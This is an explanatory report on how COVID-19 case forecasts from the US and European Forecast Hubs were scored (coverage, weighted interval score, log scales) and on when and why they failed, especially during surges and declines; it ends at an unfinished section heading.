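# Forecasting COVID-19 case numbers: how forecast errors shift across regions, groups and time, and how failing models can be tracked and corrected

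## What did COVID-19 case forecasts predict, and how is their error measured?

COVID-19 case forecasts use the data available today to predict how many new cases health authorities will report over the next few weeks. From 2020 onwards, universities, companies, government agencies and a few unaffiliated individuals published them every week for the United States, its states and more than 3,000 counties. Other groups did the same for countries in Europe. Health officials wanted the forecasts for planning. Deaths are reported long after infection, and cases usually sooner, so good case forecasts would give earlier warning than good death forecasts.

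The forecasts were often wrong, but a model could do well in one state and badly in another, or well in June and badly in December. The counties that rank worst can also change with the error measure, even between two standard measures applied to the same forecasts.

### The target: weekly reported cases

Teams forecast incidence, the number of new cases in a given period, in this case a week running from Sunday to Saturday. The count for a week is the cumulative total on its closing Saturday minus the cumulative total on the Saturday before, using figures that a centre at Johns Hopkins University collected from state and local health departments. Teams made separate forecasts for one, two, three and four weeks ahead, and this distance is the forecast's horizon. For example, for a forecast submitted between Tuesday 6 October and Monday 12 October 2020, "one week ahead" meant the week ending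 on Saturday 17 October, and "two weeks ahead" meant the week after that (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*).

An infection becomes a reported case only if the person takes a test, the test comes back positive, and the result reaches a health authority that classes it as a case. Suppose 5,000 people in a county catch the virus in each of two successive weeks, but the share of infections detected by testing drops from 40% to 20%. Reported cases fall from 2,000 to 1,000 even though the number of new infections stayed the same. A forecaster who correctly predicted 5,000 infections in the second week, but assumed testing would still detect 40% of them, would forecast 2,000 cases, twice the number reported.

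Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, note that the definition of a case changed over time and differed between states, that home tests changed what authorities saw, and that reporting delays varied from place to place. Cases were counted by the date they were reported, not the date someone caught the virus, fell ill or took a test. Lopez and colleagues also compared the first published counts with those available in April 2022. They found that 17% of the weeks they checked contained at least one day with a revised count, and that 43 of 51 jurisdictions had made revisions. In one week of April 2021, Missouri's count was negative. Dropping the revised weeks left their main results essentially unchanged, which suggests that revisions alone do not explain the errors. This is weaker evidence about the effect of slower changes in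 testing, which do not lead to revisions.

### How a Forecast Hub works

In the first weeks of the pandemic, each team published forecasts on its own website in its own format, which made them hard to compare. A Forecast Hub is a shared repository where every team submits forecasts of the same quantities, in the same file format, by the same weekly deadline, so that anyone can score and combine them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a research laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. The hub first collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalizations, and added cases in July 2020. The CDC posted the first combined case forecasts on its website on 6 August 2020 and stopped posting them in December 2021 because they had become too unreliable.

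Any team could take part by uploading a forecast file and a short description of its method to a public repository, where automatic checks verified the file's format. The Hub did not ask for the code, but it required time stamps because a forecast that its author can change later without notice is worthless as evidence. By May 2022 the repository held over 92 million individual predictions from 110 models, and in a typical week about 30 teams' main models contributed case forecasts.

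The Hub asked for unconditional forecasts, which can be checked against later case counts. It did not ask for scenario projections, which estimate case numbers under a condition, such as schools closing, and can't be checked if that condition never comes about. The distinction is less clear in practice, because most models assumed something about how people would behave in the coming weeks, whether or not their makers stated it. Of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, only three assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period.

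Each forecast was a set of quantiles. A quantile is a value paired with the predicted probability that the later count will be at or below it. For example, a 0.9 quantile of 1,400 cases for next week means a predicted 90% chance of 1,400 cases or fewer. The Hub collected 23 quantiles per forecast for deaths, but only seven for cases (0.025, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.975), because forecasting cases for every county greatly increased the amount of data. The 0.5 quantile is the median, which serves as the single best guess. The other six form prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the later count with a stated probability. The 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles enclose the 50% interval, 0.1 and 0.9 the 80% interval, and 0.025 and 0.975 the 95% interval. A sister Hub for 32 European countries opened in February 2021 and used 23 quantiles for both cases and deaths.

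### The models, the baseline and the ensemble

The teams used very different methods, which *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models* groups into a few families. Statistical models extrapolate from patterns, such as the recent trend, in past counts and related data. Compartmental models divide the population into groups such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and calculate how quickly people move from one to the next. Deep-learning models fit large neural networks to past cases and other data, such as records of how much people travel. Ensembles combine the forecasts of several models. Many teams mixed these approaches, for instance by using a statistical model to correct the systematic errors of a compartmental one. People can also forecast without a model. For *Chimeric forecasting*, researchers asked members of two online forecasting communities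 to predict the same national weekly case counts as the Hub's models.

Two of the forecasts came from the Hub itself, and most evaluations lean on them.

*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Hub built its baseline model, a deliberately naive forecast. The median for next week is this week's count. To represent uncertainty, the model lists every week-to-week change seen so far in that place, then adds the same changes with the sign reversed. If a county's count has moved by +50, −30 and +120, the list is ±50, ±30 and ±120. Adding the quantiles of that list to the latest count gives the quantiles of the forecast, and any that fall below zero are set to zero. The two-week forecast repeats this step from the one-week forecast, which widens the intervals. Because the list is symmetric,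 the baseline allows for a rise or a fall but never predicts either. A model that cannot beat the baseline is no better than a forecast made from only the latest count and the size of past changes.

At each quantile level, the ensemble takes the median of the submitted values, counting every model equally. The Hub originally used averages but switched to medians in July 2020 to limit the effect of extreme values. Suppose five models submit 0.975 quantiles of 1,400, 1,500, 1,600, 1,700 and, because of a software error, 40,000. The average is 9,240 and the median is 1,600. Such errors did occasionally appear in submissions. Ray and colleagues found that a model's past accuracy was an unreliable basis for giving it more weight, because some models went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks. The Hub also ran a weighted ensemble of the ten models with the best scores over the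 previous twelve weeks.

### Coverage, and why it is not enough

The simplest check on a probabilistic forecast is to count how often its intervals were right. Coverage is the share of observed values that fell inside the prediction intervals. For $N$ forecasts with lower limits $l_i$, upper limits $u_i$ and observed counts $y_i$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(l_i \le y_i \le u_i),$$

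where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A model's 95% intervals should have coverage of about 95% and its 50% intervals about 50%. If coverage falls short, the intervals are too narrow and the model is overconfident. If coverage is too high, they are wider than they need to be. Agreement between the stated probabilities and what actually happens goes by the name of calibration.

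Coverage is easy to understand, but useless forecasts can have perfect coverage. A team could reach exactly 95% by giving every county an interval from zero to a million cases in 19 weeks out of 20, and one that was sure to miss in the twentieth. So forecasters also care about sharpness, meaning how narrow the intervals are. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) repeats the usual rule from the statistical literature, which is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

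Average coverage can also hide periods when a model performs badly. A model's 95% intervals might contain the count 99% of the time in nine weeks out of ten, but only 59% of the time in the remaining tenth, when cases are surging. Its overall coverage would still be 95%. Misses also tend to occur together. If a model fails to predict a national wave, it misses in dozens of states in the same week, so fifty states are not fifty independent tests. For this reason, Bosse and colleagues advise against formal significance tests of calibration in most applied work.

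### From pinball loss to the weighted interval score

Coverage treats a near miss and a wild miss alike. To take distance into account one can score each quantile separately with the pinball loss. For a quantile $q$ at level $\tau$ and an observed count $y$,

$$L_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

The loss is the distance in cases between the forecast and the outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on whether the outcome is above or below the forecast. For the median, both weights are 0.5. For the 0.975 quantile, the weight is 0.975 when the outcome is above the forecast and 0.025 when it is below. This asymmetry makes sense because outcomes should rarely exceed the 0.975 quantile.

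The weighted interval score, or WIS, is twice the average pinball loss over all the quantiles of a forecast. With $n$ quantiles,

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} 2\,L_{\tau_k}(q_k, y).$$

A lower WIS is better. Because of the factor of two, the WIS of a forecast that consists only of a median equals its absolute error, so you can read the score as a number of cases.

Take a large county where a model's quantiles at 0.025, 0.5 and 0.975 are 600, 1,000 and 1,600, and where authorities then report 2,000 cases. (A real Hub forecast has four more quantiles, but the arithmetic is the same.) All three quantiles were too low. The losses are

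- 0.025 × (2,000 − 600) = 35
- 0.5 × (2,000 − 1,000) = 500
- 0.975 × (2,000 − 1,600) = 390

They add up to 925, their mean is about 308, and WIS is twice that, about 617.

The name comes from a second way of writing the same score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out for users of the Hub. It starts from a single prediction interval from $l$ to $u$ with probability $1-\alpha$, so that $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The interval score is

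$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbf{1}(y < l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - u)\,\mathbf{1}(y > u).$$

The first term is the width of the interval. The others add a penalty if the outcome lies outside, in proportion to how far outside. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, use a small example: a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and an observed value of 30. The width is 20. The outcome missed the interval by 10, which the factor 2/0.5 turns into 40, and the score is 60. WIS then combines the median $m$ with $K$ such intervals:

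$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

For US case forecasts, $K$ is 3. For the large county, $K$ is 1, the interval score is 1,000 + 40 × 400 = 17,000, and the formula again gives 617. This version has the advantage of showing where the score comes from. About 17 of the 617 points come from the width of the interval, 267 from the outcome lying above it, and 333 from the error of the median.

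If the team had widened its interval by setting the upper limit at 2,000, WIS would have dropped by 260, from 617 to 357. Had the count been 1,000, as the median suggested, the wider interval would have raised the score by less than 7, from about 17 to 23. The reduction is 39 times the increase, so between these two outcomes the wider interval gives a better expected score exactly when the chance of the high one exceeds 1 in 40, the 2.5% that a 0.975 quantile leaves above it. In the long run, a team gets its best score by stating the quantiles it believes in. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

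WIS is a fairly forgiving proper score. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, depends on the probability that a forecast gave to the exact outcome, and it penalizes a forecast very heavily if that probability was close to zero. Bracher and colleagues show that the two can disagree, using a vague forecast with a mean of 60, a sharper one with a mean of 80, and an outcome of 190. The vague forecast gets the better logarithmic score, because its long tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The sharper one gets the better WIS (88 against 104, where lower is better), because more of its probability lay near the outcome. If the numbers are hospital beds, they argue, the sharper forecast was more useful, because someone who prepared for its 95% quantile would have had 128 beds ready instead of 118. But if avoiding a bed shortage matters above all else, one may want a score that penalizes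 overconfidence heavily. In practice, the Hub's format ruled out the logarithmic score, which one cannot calculate from seven quantiles without assuming a shape for the tails.

### Relative WIS

A WIS of 617 is hard to interpret by itself, because it could be excellent for a week that took every forecaster by surprise. Relative WIS therefore compares a model's error with that of a baseline model that repeats the latest count. It is below 1 for a model that beats the baseline, and a value of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline.

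If every model forecast every place in every week, relative WIS would be a simple ratio, the model's mean WIS over the baseline's mean WIS. But teams came and went. A team that only took part in quiet months would have a flattering average. The Hub's evaluations therefore compare models in pairs, and each pair only on the forecasts that both models made. Write $\overline{\text{WIS}}_m$ and $\overline{\text{WIS}}_{m'}$ for the mean scores of models $m$ and $m'$ on the forecasts they have in common. With $M$ models in all,

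$$\theta_m = \left(\prod_{m'=1}^{M} \frac{\overline{\text{WIS}}_m}{\overline{\text{WIS}}_{m'}}\right)^{1/M}, \qquad \text{relative WIS}_m = \frac{\theta_m}{\theta_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

$\theta_m$ is the geometric mean of model $m$'s score ratios against all the models. Dividing it by the baseline's value sets the baseline at 1.

### Two counties with the same mistake

In a small county where every number in the example is 100 times smaller, the quantiles are 6, 10 and 16, and authorities report 20 cases. The relative error is the same in both counties, since the true count was double the median and a quarter above the upper limit. But WIS in the small county is only about 6.2, so the large county's forecast looks a hundred times worse on the raw scale.

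One remedy is to divide the error by population. If the large county has a million residents and the small one 10,000, both score 61.7 per 100,000 residents, but only because they have the same number of cases per resident. If the small county had 5,000 residents instead, its score would be 123, twice that of the large county. Dividing by population removes the effect of population size but not of incidence, so places in the middle of a bad outbreak will tend to look worst.

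Another remedy is to divide the model's score by the baseline's, but this can make the model look worse in the small county for a different reason. Small counts vary more in relative terms, so the baseline's intervals there are relatively wide. Suppose last week's count equalled the model's median in both counties, and the baseline's 95% interval runs from 800 to 1,200 in the large county and from 0 to 22 in the small one. In the large county the baseline scores 873, and the model's ratio to it is 617/873, or 0.71. In the small county the baseline's interval contains the outcome, so it scores only 3.7, and the model's ratio is 6.17/3.7, or 1.67. The model clearly beats the baseline in the large county but does clearly worse than it in the small one, even though its relative error is the same in both.

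The last option is to take logarithms of the forecast and the count before scoring. On that scale, 1,000 and 2,000 are as far apart as 10 and 20. Both counties then score 0.396.

| Scoring method | Large county | Small county | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIS in cases | 617 | 6.2 | large |
| WIS per 100,000 residents (populations 1,000,000 and 5,000) | 61.7 | 123 | small |
| WIS divided by the baseline's WIS | 0.71 | 1.67 | small |
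| WIS on logarithms | 0.396 | 0.396 | neither |

Relative WIS averages the scores across places before taking the ratio, so a large county can hide poor forecasts in a small one. When the two counties are pooled, the model's mean WIS is 311 and the baseline's is 439. The ratio is 0.71, the same as in the large county alone, even though the model did much worse than the naive baseline in the small county. A model can therefore have a good relative WIS for a whole country and still do worse than the baseline in most of its counties. Detecting this requires calculating the ratio for each place or for groups of similar places.

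### Which scale is right?

Bracher and colleagues defend measuring error on the raw scale. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, whereas a percentage error would treat the two as equal. This is hard to dispute if forecasts are meant to help send staff and supplies where they will do the most good. But an average on the raw scale mostly reflects errors in large places at the height of a wave.

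Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, make the case for adding a logarithmic score alongside the raw one. Part of their argument is about how epidemics grow. Early in an outbreak cases multiply, so what a forecaster has to get right is the growth rate. If a forecast starts from the correct current count and looks $t$ weeks ahead, the error of its logarithm is

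$$|\log \hat{y} - \log y| = t\,|\hat{r} - r|,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the forecast count, and $\hat{r}$ and $r$ are the forecast and the actual average growth rates per week. A median that is half the true count two weeks ahead amounts to an error of 0.35 in the weekly growth rate, wherever it happens. The raw scale is lopsided by comparison. If the truth is 1,000 cases, forecasting 2,000 gives an absolute error of 1,000 and forecasting 500 gives an error of 500, although each forecast is off by a factor of two. Models that guess low get off lightly.

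Bosse and colleagues also make a statistical argument for taking logarithms. In epidemic data, the spread of possible outcomes grows with the expected count, so even an ideal forecaster would have larger raw errors where more cases are expected. If the spread grows in proportion to the count, taking logarithms cancels the effect and the expected score is the same everywhere. They tested this on the European Hub's forecasts. At a horizon of two weeks, WIS for cases grew roughly as the median forecast to the power 0.88, so a median forecast ten times as high came with a score about seven and a half times as high. On the log scale, the relationship almost disappeared, though scores were slightly worse for small targets than for large ones.

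The choice of scale also affects which weeks' forecasts score worst. Suppose a model forecasts 100 cases at the start of a wave and 200 occur, and later forecasts 12,000 just after the peak, when cases have already fallen to 9,000. The second error is thirty times the first on the raw scale (3,000 cases against 100), but less than half the first on the log scale (0.29 against 0.69). Bosse and colleagues saw this pattern in forecasts for Germany, where overshooting a peak dominated the raw scores and missing an upswing counted for much more after the log transformation. This is a reason to look at the log scale when forecasts are meant to warn of a wave in time to act.

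Scoring on the log scale is less reliable when numbers are small. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so one first adds a constant, usually 1, to every value. In the example, this hardly changes the large county's score but lowers the small county's from 0.396 to 0.371. When Bosse and colleagues tried a much smaller constant, 0.001, the smallest countries had the largest scores. An interval that reaches down to zero also becomes very wide on the log scale, which worsens the baseline model's score in particular because its lower quantiles often stop at zero. One has to take logarithms of the forecasts and counts before scoring them, because taking the logarithm of a finished score gives a measure that is no longer proper and rewards forecasts that are too narrow.

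None of these scales is right for every purpose. A claim that forecasts were worst in rural counties, in large cities or at the peak of a wave is incomplete without the scale used to measure the error.

### Subpopulations and distribution shift

A subpopulation is any subset of places or people for which one can measure a model's error separately, such as a single state or all counties below a certain size. Lopez and colleagues, for example, sorted US counties into five equal groups by population. Counties in the smallest group had fewer than 8,908 residents, and those in the largest had more than 93,230. The Hub's forecasts are for places, so nobody can score them directly for older people or for an ethnic group. One can only compare places where the group makes up a larger or smaller share of residents, and a difference in error between those places may have other causes.

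Distribution shift is a change in the process that generates the data, so that patterns a model learned earlier no longer hold. A new variant that spreads faster is a shift, because the same recent case counts now lead to higher counts next week. So is a move from laboratory tests to home tests, which changes the number of reported cases even if infections stay the same. A rise in cases alone is not a shift. If cases grow this winter as they did last winter, a model that learned from last winter can still predict the rise. Shifts can also be local. If one state redefines what it counts as a case and its neighbours do not, a model's error may jump in that state while the national average error barely changes.

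## When during the pandemic did case forecasts fail?

Case forecasts failed most when reported cases were changing fast. In the United States, the worst periods were the start of the winter wave in November 2020, the rise of the Delta variant in summer 2021, and the arrival of the Omicron variant that December. Most of the evidence comes from an evaluation by Lopez and colleagues that covers the whole period when the CDC published case forecasts.

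### How the main US evaluation worked

Between 28 July 2020 and 21 December 2021, 67 teams submitted almost 15 million case forecasts to the US Hub. Lopez and colleagues kept 9.7 million of them. They required teams to provide all seven quantiles at every horizon from one to four weeks, and to submit forecasts for at least half of the weeks in the study. Teams also had to cover at least 50 states and territories, or at least three quarters of the counties in each size group. This left 26 models from 24 teams, including the Hub's baseline and ensemble.

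The rules exclude teams that submitted forecasts for only a few easy months, but a team could still miss almost half of the study and be included. One model's 95% intervals had close to the right coverage in every epidemic phase, but its team stopped submitting in June 2021, so we don't know how well it would have forecast cases during the Delta or Omicron waves.

The analysis by epidemic phase also uses only a small share of the 9.7 million forecasts. It includes only those for the states and the District of Columbia, while about 97% of the total are for counties. The evidence is also limited because the study period contains just three large national surges, however many forecasts were made.

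### The worst weeks

The ensemble's forecasts first failed in November 2020. As the winter wave began, its 95% intervals for the following week contained fewer than half of the case counts that states and territories later reported. Coverage fell below 50% again during the Delta and Omicron waves.

Forecasts also failed when cases were about to fall. In January 2021 the ensemble underestimated how steeply national cases would drop, and the reported count was inside the 95% interval only at the one-week horizon. In December 2021 it underestimated how steeply cases would rise. The last forecasts the CDC posted, that month, had the highest WIS of the whole period for the nation, the states and the large counties. In most places the later counts were outside the 95% interval at all four horizons.

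Raw WIS is harder to interpret than coverage because it rises with the number of cases. It was high for every model in December 2020 and January 2021 and low in June 2021, but there were also far more cases in winter. Concluding that fast change makes forecasts fail therefore requires separating the speed of change from the number of cases.

### Growth, peak, decline and low point

Lopez and colleagues first sorted every week in every state into one of four epidemic phases, using published estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. Infections grow when this number is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. The researchers labelled a week as increasing if the number had a 90% probability of being above 1, and as decreasing if it had a 90% probability of being below 1. If unclear weeks fell between two increasing or two decreasing periods,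 they got the same label as those periods. Unclear weeks between an increase and a decrease were labelled a peak, and those between a decrease and an increase a nadir, or low point.

Second, they fitted a regression for each model, which estimates how its score depends on the phase while holding other things constant:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \text{WIS}_{t,l,h}\right] = \beta_0 + \alpha_{p[t,l]} + \gamma_h + f(\log \text{cases}_{t,l}).$$

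Here $t$ is the week, $l$ the state and $h$ the horizon. The quantity of interest is $\alpha$, which depends on the phase $p$ that the state was in that week. $\gamma_h$ accounts for longer horizons being harder to forecast, and $f$ is a smooth curve that accounts for scores rising with the number of cases. The researchers also rescaled both logarithms to mean zero and standard deviation one, which makes the calculation more stable. From the fitted regression they calculated each model's expected WIS in each phase at an average level of cases. They then divided it by the baseline model's expected WIS over all phases together, so that the divisor was the same in every phase.

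After this adjustment, most models scored better than the yardstick at peaks and low points, and worse while cases were rising or falling. Most teams did worst while cases were rising. Coverage of the 95% intervals was best at low points for nearly every team and mostly too low in the other phases. Large case numbers therefore don't fully explain the failures during surges.

The baseline, which always predicts that cases will stay at the latest count, beat most teams in the increasing and decreasing phases because its intervals were wider. The Hub's ensemble beat the baseline in all four phases, though its intervals, like those of most teams, were too narrow.

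### Too low on the way up, too high on the way down

Teams generally forecast too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. In several of the worst periods, the ensemble and other models predicted a probable or possible change in the right direction, but cases changed much faster than predicted.

Lopez and colleagues also checked the direction of the forecasts separately from their size. They labelled a forecast "increasing" if its whole 50% interval was above the last known count, meaning that the forecast probability of a rise was at least 75%. They labelled it "decreasing" if the whole interval was below that count, and otherwise "stable or uncertain", which was the most common label. Only a minority of forecasts for the increasing and decreasing phases were labelled "increasing" or "decreasing". "Increasing" forecasts were most common for weeks that turned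 out to be peaks, and models often predicted further declines for weeks that turned out to be low points.

Forecasts are labeled by comparing them with the last known count, not with the week just before the target, so the labels are weaker evidence than they seem that the models detected a wave only when it was over. Suppose a state reports 1,000 cases this week and peaks at 2,500 three weeks later. A forecast of 1,800 for the peak week is labeled "increasing", which is the correct direction from today's count, but it is 700 cases too low. This is how "increasing" forecasts could be most common for peaks even though most teams' forecasts for peaks were too low.

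Some forecasts overshot peaks, occasionally by a huge margin. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* gives an example from Massachusetts in the Omicron wave. On 3 January 2022 the state had a seven-day average of 18,031 new cases a day, up from 4,461 three weeks earlier. Using the data available that day, one model produced a median forecast for 31 January of over 83,520 cases a day, with an 80% interval from 52,472 to 138,315. Cases peaked at 23,204 five days after the forecast date and fell to 4,726 by 31 January. The median forecast was almost 18 times the actual number, and even the lower end of the interval was more than twice the wave's peak.

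Four more weeks at the growth rate of the previous three weeks would have led to about 116,000 cases a day, so the model's median forecast already included a slowdown in growth. A second forecast in the same example used cases by the date of report instead of the date of the test, and predicted an almost flat line at around 20,000. This was much closer, but still about four times too high.

### Would a perfect forecaster show the same pattern?

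Judging forecasts by phase is open to a statistical objection, because sorting weeks by what happened later can make forecasts look too low in growth and too high in decline even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose that cases are equally likely to double or halve next week, and nobody can know which. The best possible forecast gives both outcomes equal weight, so its median is too low whenever cases double and too high whenever they halve.

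Cramer and colleagues also warn, in their evaluation of death forecasts, that scoring only the turning points may reward models that regularly predict dramatic changes, including in the many weeks when little changes.

Very low coverage in some weeks does not prove that a model's intervals are too narrow on average. In theory, a model with exactly 95% coverage overall could have coverage below 50% in almost a tenth of its weeks.

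The objection cannot explain the low coverage across all weeks together, because that figure involves no selection. Lopez and colleagues found that no team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of the later counts at the national, state or county level. Only one team's 95% intervals had at least 90% coverage at all three levels, and the lowest coverage for any team was 23%. So the models were overconfident, but it is harder to tell how much of the one-sided error in each phase a better forecaster could have avoided.

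### Could bad data explain the failures?

Health authorities sometimes uploaded weeks of delayed reports on a single day, which produced a spike that no model could predict. To check whether such anomalies accounted for their results, Lopez and colleagues ran three algorithms that flag counts outside the range expected from the surrounding 21 days. They treated a count as an outlier if at least two algorithms flagged it. About 3% of the weeks they checked contained at least one outlier. When they reran the regressions without these weeks and the week after each, the results were comparable. Dropping the revised weeks also gave comparable results. The main analysis had already excluded the few weeks with negative counts and a week in which Florida reported no cases.

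These checks show that the pattern by phase does not depend on a few outliers in the data used for scoring. They are less informative about the data the teams had when they made their forecasts. If reporting delays in a state made the start of a wave look milder than it was, a forecast could be wrong even if no single count was odd enough to flag.

### Why death forecasts did better

Cramer and colleagues used largely the same methods to evaluate the Hub's forecasts of weekly deaths from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Eighteen of 28 death models beat the baseline, compared with only seven of 22 case models in states and territories. The death ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of the observed counts and its 50% intervals contained 53%, both close to the intended shares.

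The most likely reason is that deaths come later than cases. Suppose that 1% of people with a reported infection die, on average three weeks after the report. If weekly reported cases jump from 10,000 to 20,000 this week, a model can predict that weekly deaths will rise from about 100 to about 200 in three weeks, without predicting future cases. Routine surveillance data contain no comparable early signal for case forecasts. Of the 28 death models, 24 used case reports as an input, and two of the other four were naive models. Lopez and colleagues point to forecasts of hospital admissions in France, which also used local case reports and did well.

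Death forecasts were still worst when deaths changed quickly. Cramer and colleagues found the same pattern of error in four regional waves, with forecasts too low as deaths rose and too high as they fell. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the later counts in North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. An early signal also has limited benefit, since death forecasts had around 76% more error four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

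The comparison slightly favors death forecasts, because their evaluation ended before the Omicron wave, during which case forecasts were least accurate. But both evaluations include the winter of 2020 and the Delta wave, so Omicron alone cannot explain why death forecasts did better. The delay between cases and deaths makes deaths easier to forecast, but it also makes death forecasts less useful as a warning.

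### The first months of 2020

The US evaluation starts half a year into the pandemic. *Backtesting the predictability of COVID-19* (Gordeev, Singer and colleagues, 2020) covers the earlier period, testing three simple models on 253 countries and regions between January and June 2020. One model repeated the latest total, one extended recent growth at a slowing rate, and one was a compartmental model. Backtesting means fitting a model only to data up to a past date and comparing its forecast with what followed. The researchers refitted the models every day.

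Their error measure was the root mean squared difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual case numbers. It translates into a typical factor by which a forecast was off, so an error of 0.69 means a factor of 2. The values for the two models that predicted growth were roughly as follows.

| Period | 7 days ahead | 28 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Early March 2020 | 1.3 (factor 3.7) | 5 (factor 150) |
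| Middle to end of March | 0.4 (factor 1.5) | 1.5 (factor 4.5) |
| By June | 0.1 to 0.2 (factor 1.1 to 1.2) | 0.5 (factor 1.6) |

Gordeev and colleagues attribute the improvement to the growing amount of data. More data surely helped at the start, when the compartmental model did worse than repeating the latest total in regions with very few cases. But the models were forecasting cumulative cases, the total since the pandemic began, so the error shrinks as the total grows even if the forecasts get no better. In a region with 1,000 cases so far and 1,000 more next week, a model that always predicts zero new cases has an error of 0.69. In a region with 100,000 cases so far and 5,000 more next week, its error is only 0.05, although it has missed five times as many cases. The study's baseline also predicted zero new cases, and its error fell over the same months.

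The table is good evidence that forecasts in early March 2020 were nearly useless a month ahead, but it provides little evidence that forecasters got better at predicting new cases. The later US results had their worst scores at the very end, so they do not suggest steady progress either.

### Has the pattern persisted?

Most of the evidence since 2021 is about hospitals. The US Hub, which the CDC now coordinates, collects forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions, as CDC's *Behind the Model* explains. Admissions are a different target from cases and have a different delay after infection, so later studies can show whether forecasts still fail at the same moments but not whether case forecasts have improved.

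*Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* reports that errors in England's combined projections of admissions were largest in the first Omicron wave, with a maximum on 5 January 2022, on both the raw and the logarithmic scale. On the logarithmic scale, errors were generally highest around peaks and troughs. This seems to contradict the US finding that peaks and low points were the easier phases, but at least part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies date an error. The US study assigned each error to the phase of the week being forecast, so a projection made at the peak that misses the coming fall counts as a failure in the decreasing phase. If one instead assigns the error to the day the forecast was made, the same mistake counts as a failure at the peak.

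More recent COVID-19 waves have been smaller and slower, which makes them easier to forecast. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) found that COVID-19 admissions changed slowly that winter and were forecast accurately. Influenza rose steeply, and its forecast errors grew until the peak in late December. The direction of COVID-19 admissions was harder to forecast than their level. The forecasters also gave probabilities that admissions would rise by at least 20% over two weeks, fall by at least 20%, or do neither. These forecasts scored 280% worse on average than combinations of three models that the researchers built after the season. The comparison somewhat favours the later combinations, which used revised data and the final versions of the models. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and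 forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Young and colleagues, 2026) found that COVID-19 forecasts for the 2025 season were slow to pick up the early rise but then mostly captured the data.

Published results for the US Hub's 2024–25 season give little indication of when forecasts failed. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026) report an average WIS of 29 for the Hub's ensemble of admission forecasts, against 26 for a model written by an AI system and tested retrospectively. Both figures are averages over the whole season, so they cannot show whether the errors came from the rise, the peak or the fall. In *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, Shemetov and Weber (2025) report that their early forecasts at Carnegie Mellon University relied on what had been normal for the time of year and badly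 overestimated admissions in states that had no winter wave. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 5, 2025* (2025) still warned users of its influenza forecasts that ensembles "may not reliably predict rapid changes in disease trends".

Schienle (2026) provides more detailed evidence from Germany, where eight models in a joint project forecast two indicators during the 2024–25 season: visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections, and hospital admissions for severe ones. Both indicators include other infections besides COVID-19. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and most models beat simple benchmarks, a clear improvement on the US case forecasts of 2020 and 2021. But many models predicted curves that were too flat and that turned down too early. For severe infections, they predicted a peak in late January, but it came in mid-February. Predicting the peak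 too early makes forecasts too low in the last weeks of the rise, as most US case forecasts were. The Massachusetts forecast made the opposite error, predicting growth for weeks after the peak.

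## Why are case numbers so hard to forecast when they start to rise or fall?

Case numbers multiply, so a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in cases within a month. Errors in the growth rate are harder to explain. Case data show few signs of a turn before it happens, authorities change how they count cases, and people, governments and new variants alter how fast infections spread.

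### How errors in growth compound

An error in the weekly growth rate adds up from week to week on the logarithmic scale, so it compounds in case numbers. The table shows the factor by which a forecast that starts from the correct count ends up too high or too low.

| Forecast weekly growth | Actual weekly growth | Error after one week | Error after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.4 | factor 1.07 | factor 1.3 |
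| 1.0 (flat) | 1.5 | factor 1.5 | factor 5.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | factor 1.9 | factor 12.4 |

The large errors come from changes in the growth rate. Even fast growth is easy to forecast if it stays steady, because a model can extrapolate it. Suppose a state has 1,000 weekly cases, and cases have been growing 1.5-fold every week. If that growth continues, the state will have about 5,060 weekly cases four weeks later, but if cases start to fall by 20% a week, it will have about 410. A forecaster who considers both plausible needs an interval that covers a twelvefold range.

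Compounding explains why errors get so large, but not why most teams' intervals were too narrow, since anyone can do this calculation in advance.

### Can anyone predict a turning point?

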